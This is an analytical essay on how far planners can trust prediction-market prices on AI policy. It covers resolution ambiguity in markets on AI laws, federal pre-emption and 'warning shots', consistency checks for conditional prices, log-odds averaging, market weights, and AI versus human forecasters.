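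Schwarz thinks the heavily traded policy markets are accurate but sees little sign that anyone uses them. He makes an exception for 196 tariff markets, with $144 million in trades, because businesses can act on the answers. He regards most of the rest as betting on the Trump administration's changes of mind.

He is harsher about the few dozen AI markets. Kalshi's weekly market on the best AI model closes too soon to help anyone plan, and depends on a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. He can't imagine a policymaker learning much about AI regulation from such markets. (His own company's forecasts compete with these markets, but his description of the questions is easy to check.)

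Schwarz's pandemic example is closer to what a planner would want from a market on AI disasters. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it listed weekly questions on case numbers and vaccinations, which drew only about $8,000 each. One, on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 COVID cases in late December, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and resolved YES. A single miss at 3% is weak evidence, but Schwarz also found that no hospital system or government body had started using these prices. He concludes that markets are good at tracking risks already in the news but bad at detecting new ones.

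### Three prices near 30%

In spring 2026, traders on three sites seemed to agree about the chance of a federal AI law by the end of the year:

| Site | Date | Price | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | March | 32% | A law bans or restricts the creation, training, use or trade of products based on language models |
| Polymarket | May | 30% | The US enacts an AI safety bill |
| Manifold | May | 26% | A law or executive order puts at least one new safety requirement on a private company |

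Kalshi's terms, as given in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, would probably exclude a federal version of SB 53, because a law that made companies publish safety plans and report incidents would not restrict how they train a model or what people do with it. Such a law would qualify on Manifold and, most likely, on Polymarket. A law against using chatbots as therapists would qualify on Kalshi but might not be an "AI safety bill". An executive order could qualify only on Manifold.

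The three prices are therefore for different events, and their closeness is partly a coincidence. It also isn't strong evidence that three independent crowds agree, because Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* had only $1,900 of liquidity (the money available to trade against) and nobody had traded in the previous 24 hours.

Federal pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws, has caused even more trouble. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz then turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Traders in the Manifold market *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* asked whether that still counted as a ban. The market's creator replied that a penalty of $500 million per state would not be enough to count,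 that $40 billion might be, and that a truly ambiguous case would probably end in refunds.

Nobody had to decide about the amounts in between, because the Senate removed the provision on July 1. The vote was 99 to 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). A day earlier, reports had described a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who then led the effort to remove the provision. About 100 people traded in the market with the disputed penalty. Another 61 traded M120,000 in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, which resolved NO. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened only on June 30, so its forecasters had even less time to be useful.

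Later pre-emption markets use different definitions again. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38% with six traders in November 2025 and at 24% with 13 traders the following March. Even a law that overrides a few kinds of state rules would count, but an executive order would not, so the order against state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025 did not resolve the market. Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation be in* stood at 34% with five traders. It requires a ban on nearly all state AI regulation, but the creator might accept something other than a law, and the deadline is 2030. Because the two markets cover different events, averaging the 24% and the 34% would not give the probability of any event.

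Some prices in this area come from markets with almost no traders. A Manifold market on federal pre-emption of SB 53 showed 50% with one trader. Another, *Will US BIS announce a new export control update affecting AI accelerators*, showed 75% with no traders, so the number was just the creator's opening guess.

### Events of 2026 that fit two answers

Suppose someone had opened a market at the start of 2026 on whether the United States would license advanced AI models that year. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many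 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

If a framework is voluntary but companies fear the consequences of refusing, a market that requires a law or rule creating a licence would resolve NO, while a market on whether companies need the government's approval in practice could resolve YES. Metaculus users once gave a 35% chance to a federal law, regulation or executive order "mandating" safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. On a plain reading, the word "mandating" excludes a voluntary framework of this kind.

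Company decisions are just as hard to classify. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Whether this counts as a pause depends on a market's wording, because the company postponed a training run instead of stopping one and continued smaller-scale research. A market on whether a leading company would delay a frontier model for safety reasons should resolve YES, but one that required a three-month halt, or a halt to all research, should resolve NO.

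A planner might learn very little even from a clear YES. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Someone who had bought YES because they expected a serious slowdown would have won the bet even though their reason for buying was wrong.

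An agreement between governments may have no written text to judge. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

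| Event | A question that should resolve YES | A question that should resolve NO |
|---|---|---|
| US model framework | Will a US agency force a company to withdraw a frontier model? | Will a US law require a licence to release a frontier model? |
| Anthropic's delay | Will a leading company postpone training a model for safety reasons? | Will a leading company stop all training for three months? |
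| Talks in Shenzhen | Will a US official announce an agreement with China on military AI? | Will the US and China sign a text on military AI? |

The AI Pathways panel gave a 16% chance to a stricter agreement, a US–China treaty by 2030 that would require both countries to be open about their large training runs. Nothing from Shenzhen comes close to requiring that.

The question "Will the European Union delay the AI Act?" would have the same weakness, because different parts of the act take effect on different dates. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's powers to inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers still took effect on August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The question needs to specify which articles and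 dates it covers and whether a proposal counts as a delay.

In a conditional market, this kind of doubt can affect both the outcome and the condition. If traders think a law has a 50% chance of passing, and a 20% chance that the creator would reject it on a technicality if it did, they will price the market at 40%. If the condition is also ambiguous, they have to guess which borderline incidents will count, and whether those incidents are the ones most likely to lead to a law.

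### A "warning shot" before October 2026

In AI safety, a warning shot is an event that alarms people into taking the danger more seriously. In late 2025, the 69 traders in Manifold's market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* put the chance at 18%. The market's terms are much narrower than its title. They require a single event to make several major AI organizations shift sharply and at once towards alignment work, for example by announcing new priorities or no longer publishing research that makes AI more capable. A disaster that companies ignored would not count, even if it killed many people.

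That makes the market a poor guide to the chance of an AI disaster, though a planner who skimmed the title might read it as one. One trader suggested that the real question was whether companies would *need* a warning shot. The market would be even worse as a trigger for a market on an AI law, because governments are probably more willing to act when companies have already reacted strongly.

The details are also inconsistent. One sentence requires more than two labs to change course, and another requires at least two of six listed organizations to do so. The list omits Anthropic and includes both Google and DeepMind, which Google owns, so a single company's decision might count as two.

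Anthropic's six-week delay would have failed almost every part of the test. It came after the deadline, involved one unlisted company, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. A trader had earlier asked whether OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might count, and another replied that it continued gradual trends and that no single event had caused it.

### Conditional markets on AI policy

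The veto of SB 1047 also ended most of the conditional markets on the bill without testing their forecasts. Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models from more than 10* was priced at 55%, with 13 traders. Nine days before the veto, other Manifold markets put the chance that the condition would be met at about 25%. According to Manifold, traders were refunded on October 22, more than three weeks after the veto. Another market was at 12% on whether at least two AI organizations would move much of their work out of California if the bill passed, as its opponents had warned. Because of the veto, that forecast can't be checked.

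The reverse condition, that the bill would fail, was met when it was vetoed. On September 20, 2024, traders gave a 61% chance that, on that condition, someone would release an open-source model before 2027 that was large enough for the bill to have covered. The bill's threshold was 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Since the veto, this has been an ordinary market whose trades can no longer be refunded, which is not true of most conditional markets in this field.

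Manifold users also gave a measure like SB 1047 a 72% chance of passing if it was on the 2026 ballot. The closest available market on the trigger, in Manifold's list of related questions, was at 49%, but it covered *any* AI measure on the California ballot. The chance of one resembling SB 1047 must have been lower, perhaps much lower. Trigger probabilities often have this problem because the closest market rarely defines the trigger in quite the same way as the conditional market.

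A joint contract avoids the mismatch by putting both events in one market. In Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?*, 16 traders priced the four combinations of whether the bill became law and whether Meta made its Llama 4 model open source. The prices were 4% for "law, open", 4% for "law, not open", 71% for "no law, open" and 21% for "no law, not open". These imply a 50% chance of an open Llama 4 with the law (4/8) and 77% without it (71/92).

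The 50% comes from two small, equal prices, and it might only mean that traders hadn't tried to tell the two outcomes apart, not that SB 1047 threatened open-source AI. After the veto, Manifold still showed the two at 0.6% each. Those prices implied the same 50% chance if the bill became law, and a 1.2% chance that it would, though it no longer had any prospect of passing.

Other conditional markets will stay open for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional-trees study inspired Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, on whether AI will reduce the world's population below 5,000. It has eight conditional answers, and six of them form pairs in which exactly one trigger must happen:

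| Trigger | Price if it happens | Price if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI disempowers people through administrative systems before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

These prices can be checked against each other without waiting until 2100. The overall chance of the outcome is the average of the two prices in each pair, weighted by the chance of the trigger, so it must lie between them. It is at least 13% according to the second row and at most 13% according to the third, so it must be exactly 13%. That is possible only if it is certain that nobody will shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 and that revenue will keep doubling. Administrative disempowerment would then have a 19% chance (5/26), about half of the 37% that experts gave it in the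 study. Rounding allows a little slack, but hardly anyone would accept all of those beliefs.

The remaining two answers are the most relevant to AI governance. Traders put the chance of the outcome at 66% after an AI catastrophe with an insufficient response, and at 4% after one with a sufficient response. A planner who quoted those numbers to show how much a good response matters would be relying on two people, who had traded M230 between them.

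## How much weight to give a price

A strategist who finds a conditional price on an AI law can check it, then decide how far to move her own estimate toward it.

Suppose someone at a policy institute finds a Manifold market on whether Congress will require licences for the most powerful AI models by the end of 2028 if an AI incident causes at least $1 billion of damage by the end of 2027. The price is 40%.

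### Reading the market

Ideally, a reader makes her own estimate before she sees the price, because the price is hard to disregard afterwards. Even professionals rely on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, shows participants the market price on many questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) quotes a superforecaster who wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

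She could reasonably start with a base rate. If she listed 20 past disasters that led to calls for federal licensing and found that Congress acted in time after three of them, the base rate would be 15%. It may help a little to break the question into smaller ones, such as whether a committee would take up a bill and whether the president would sign it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI forecaster answer 500 questions with and without first working through three to five smaller ones. The smaller questions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, though some of the improvement may come from the extra research.

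Then she can turn to the market:

1. Read the resolution rules and the creator's comments. If she can't tell how the market would treat an executive order or a voluntary scheme, the price is partly a forecast of the creator's ruling.
2. Estimate the trigger's probability, from an ordinary market on the same event if there is one. Below about 10%, traders have little reason to correct even large errors.
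3. Count the people who have traded, leaving out automated accounts, and check whether several of them have traded in the past week.
4. Look for a market on the same outcome if the trigger does *not* happen. If the two prices are nearly equal, traders may have copied the ordinary forecast into both.
5. Check that the prices fit together.
6. Combine the price with her own estimate.

### Checking that the prices fit together

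The cases in which trigger and outcome both happen are only some of the cases in which the outcome happens. So P(trigger) × P(outcome | trigger) can't be larger than P(outcome), which gives an upper limit for the conditional price:

P(outcome | trigger) ≤ P(outcome) / P(trigger).

If there is also an "if not" market, she can do a stricter check. The two conditional prices, weighted by the chance of each branch, must add up to the ordinary price:

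P(outcome) = P(trigger) × P(outcome | trigger) + (1 − P(trigger)) × P(outcome | no trigger).

Suppose the prices are 12% for the law, 40% for the trigger, 40% for the law if the trigger happens, and 5% for the law if it doesn't. Given the first two prices, the third can't be above 12/40, or 30%, so 40% is too high. The stricter check fails too, because the last three prices imply a price for the law of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5%, or 19%, not 12%.

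| Market | Price | Price that would fit the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incident | 40% | 20% |
| Licensing law, with or without an incident | 12% | 19% |
| Licensing law if there is an incident | 40% | 22.5% |
| Licensing law if there is no incident | 5% | None (it would have to be negative) |

Either at least one price is wrong or the markets cover different events. It makes sense to check the definitions and deadlines first. The incident market might count each death as $10 million of damage, as Manifold's real incident market does, while the conditional markets count only financial losses. If she thinks an incident under the narrower definition is 20% likely, all four numbers are consistent. If the definitions already match, she should distrust the price with the least trading. That will often be the conditional price, which she could replace with 22.5%.

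A gap of two or three points isn't worth worrying about, since one market may have reacted to news before another. Passing the checks means little when the trigger is unlikely. If the trigger had a 5% chance, the upper limit in this example would be 240%, which rules out nothing. Raising the conditional price from 40% to 60% would then raise the weighted sum by only one point.

### Averaging in log-odds

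Suppose the definitions explain the mismatch, so she has a price of 40%, a trigger of 20% and her own estimate of 15%. When combining two forecasts of small probabilities, it is better to average their log-odds than their percentages. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 40% has −0.41 and 15% has −1.73.

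If she gives the market a weight of 0.3 and her own estimate the other 0.7, the combined log-odds are

0.3 × (−0.41) + 0.7 × (−1.73) = −1.34.

To turn log-odds L back into a probability, she calculates 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which gives about 21%.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets averaging log-odds as averaging the evidence behind the forecasts. Differences between small probabilities affect this average more than they affect an ordinary one. Suppose a forecaster weighted the market and her own estimate equally, then lowered her estimate from 5% to 1%, a large change of mind. With a market price of 40%, the ordinary average would fall only from 22.5% to 20.5%, while the log-odds average would fall from 16% to 8%. This sensitivity also makes a careless estimate of 0.1% dangerous, because it would pull the combined estimate below 1% even with a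 weight of 0.3 on the market.

Any average of forecasts may be too cautious. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that a weighted average doesn't fully combine the forecasters' separate information, and they recommend pushing it further from the middle. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites forecasting tournaments in which this improved scores. But if two forecasters are relying on the same evidence, a plain log-odds average is already right. Manifold's traders have probably read the same news and history of failed bills as the strategist, so she has no good reason to push her 21% lower.

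### Choosing the weight

No study has established the right weight for a low-stakes conditional market on AI policy. Studies of ordinary markets have found best weights from zero to nearly one:

- For flu, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) looked for the best mix of a market's forecasts and the combined forecast of a group of flu models. By Brier score, the best mix ignored the market.
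- *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined an AI system's forecasts with market prices. In heavily traded markets the best mix gave the price about two-thirds of the weight and did better than either source alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, most of the weight went to the AI.
- In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market alone had a Brier score of 0.176. Giving AI forecasts a fifth of the weight made it 0.179, and giving them half made it 0.189.

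The right weight therefore depends on how good the market is and what the alternative is. For the licensing market, reasonable weights might be:

| Weight on the market | Combined estimate | Conditions that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | A trigger of 5% or less, a handful of traders, no trades for a month, or vague rules |
| 0.3 | 21% | A trigger of 10% to 30%, a dozen or more human traders, some trading in the past week |
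| 0.6 | 28% | A trigger near 50%, dozens of traders, trades in the past day, clear rules, and prices that fit together |

Nobody has tested these rules of thumb. If only the market's creator has set the price, the weight should be zero. *TimeSeek* (2026) points out that simple averages perform well when nobody knows the right weights. Equal weights would give about 26% here. They are a sensible default for two forecasts of similar quality, but are harder to defend when one forecast comes from a market that people have stopped watching.

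In the table, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the answer by only 11 points. Uncertainty about her base rate can matter more. If the base rate could plausibly be anything from 8% to 25%, the answer at a weight of 0.3 ranges from 14% to 29%, a difference of 15 points. So she may learn more from an extra hour on the history of licensing laws than from an extra hour on the market.

### Professional, expert and AI forecasters

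She could also hire professional forecasters. They don't have to tie up money, and she can pay them whether or not the trigger happens, so they still have a reason to do the work when the trigger has only a 2% chance of happening. But a team of human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch answered one of his questions in five minutes for $8.

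On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus' professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), whereas a year earlier they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

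A similar claim about ForecastBench is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though it acknowledged that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, which isn't how its teams normally work. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells its teams' forecasts, but the objection is fair.

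For a strategist who already has a market price, it matters more whether the AI is just repeating it. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. This is good evidence for trusting ordinary market prices, and a reason to tell an AI forecaster not to look them up, because otherwise the strategist may count the same price twice.

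The AI needs to search for other information. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average forecast of language models answering from memory had about twice the Brier score (lower is better) of Manifold's prices on the same date.

AI forecasters have done reasonably well on policy. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated in autumn 2025, 337 were about regulatory and policy actions. The best model scored 0.134 on the full set, compared with about 0.21 for always giving the base rate. The researchers work at FutureSearch, which sells such forecasts. But the models leaned towards "yes", with average forecasts between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events happened. The researchers also noticed that large institutions almost never carried out a plan within three months of announcing it. An AI forecast that a regulator will meet its own deadline therefore deserves some suspicion.

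Conditional questions are harder for language models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far. They used computer games because a game can be replayed a thousand times from the same point to find the true probabilities. They gave 24 models a report on a strategy game and asked for a forecast, then revealed one fact about the game's future and asked again. When the fact really mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Every model did worse than a simple base rate that ignored the new fact.

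The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the base rate came from other games, which the models hadn't seen. The researchers also asked for the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the models might do better with more reasoning. Still, the result suggests trusting an AI more on whether an incident would make a law more likely than on the size of the increase.

In a city-building game, all 24 models also overestimated rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events that happened about 1.5% of the time, which is a reason to be careful with an AI's estimate of an unlikely trigger. On questions about AI itself, however, forecasters' estimates have tended to be too low. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous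 mathematical problems) by the end of the year. AI did solve one that year, so a trigger that depends on what AI can do may be more likely than forecasters think.

Alexander also reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. One advantage of AI is that the strategist can ask for all four probabilities in the licensing example and run the same checks on the answers. She can also ask directly what a policy would cause, a question no market can pay out on. Hardly anyone has tested how good AI's answers to such questions are.

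Panels of experts know the subject but may share a bias. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares experts' forecasts of six American political events with those of Metaculus and three AI systems, and adjusts the experts' numbers for their past pessimism. Nobody can make that adjustment for experts on AI law, because too few of their forecasts have resolved. The conditional-trees study showed that experts and superforecasters can also disagree about AI by a factor of more than 60, so the answer may depend on which panel is asked.

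### When a rough number is good enough

A forecast only has to be accurate enough to settle the decision. The strategist can work out the probability at which she would change her mind, then check whether it falls inside her range of plausible estimates. For the licensing law, a base rate between 8% and 25% and a market weight between 0.1 and 0.6 give a range of 10% to 34%.

Suppose her institute is deciding whether to draft a licensing bill now, so that it is ready if an incident happens. Drafting costs $50,000 in staff time. If there is an incident and Congress then passes a licensing law, the institute values having had a good text ready at $5 million. With q for the chance of the incident and p for the chance of a law after it, drafting is worthwhile if

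q × p × $5,000,000 > $50,000.

With a 20% chance of an incident, the break-even value of p is 5%. Even the bottom of her range is twice that, so she should draft the bill, and it makes no difference whether the right number is 17%, 21% or 28%. (If a ready text would also make a law more likely, the case for drafting is stronger.)

Now suppose the draft would be useless without sponsors and a coalition behind it, and the whole campaign costs $300,000. The break-even probability rises to 30%, which is inside her range. At her best estimate of 21%, the expected benefit is only $210,000, so she shouldn't run the campaign. At 34%, the top of her range, the expected benefit would be $340,000, so not running it gives up at most $40,000 on average, and probably much less. It would make no sense to spend that much on a team of professionals to improve the estimate, but an $8 AI forecast is easily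 worth buying.

The chance of the incident deserves at least as much attention as the conditional estimate. If p is 21%, the draft is worthwhile only if the incident is at least about 5% likely, and the full campaign only if it is more than about 29% likely. An error of ten percentage points in the chance of the incident could therefore reverse the decision about the campaign, even if the conditional estimate is exactly right.
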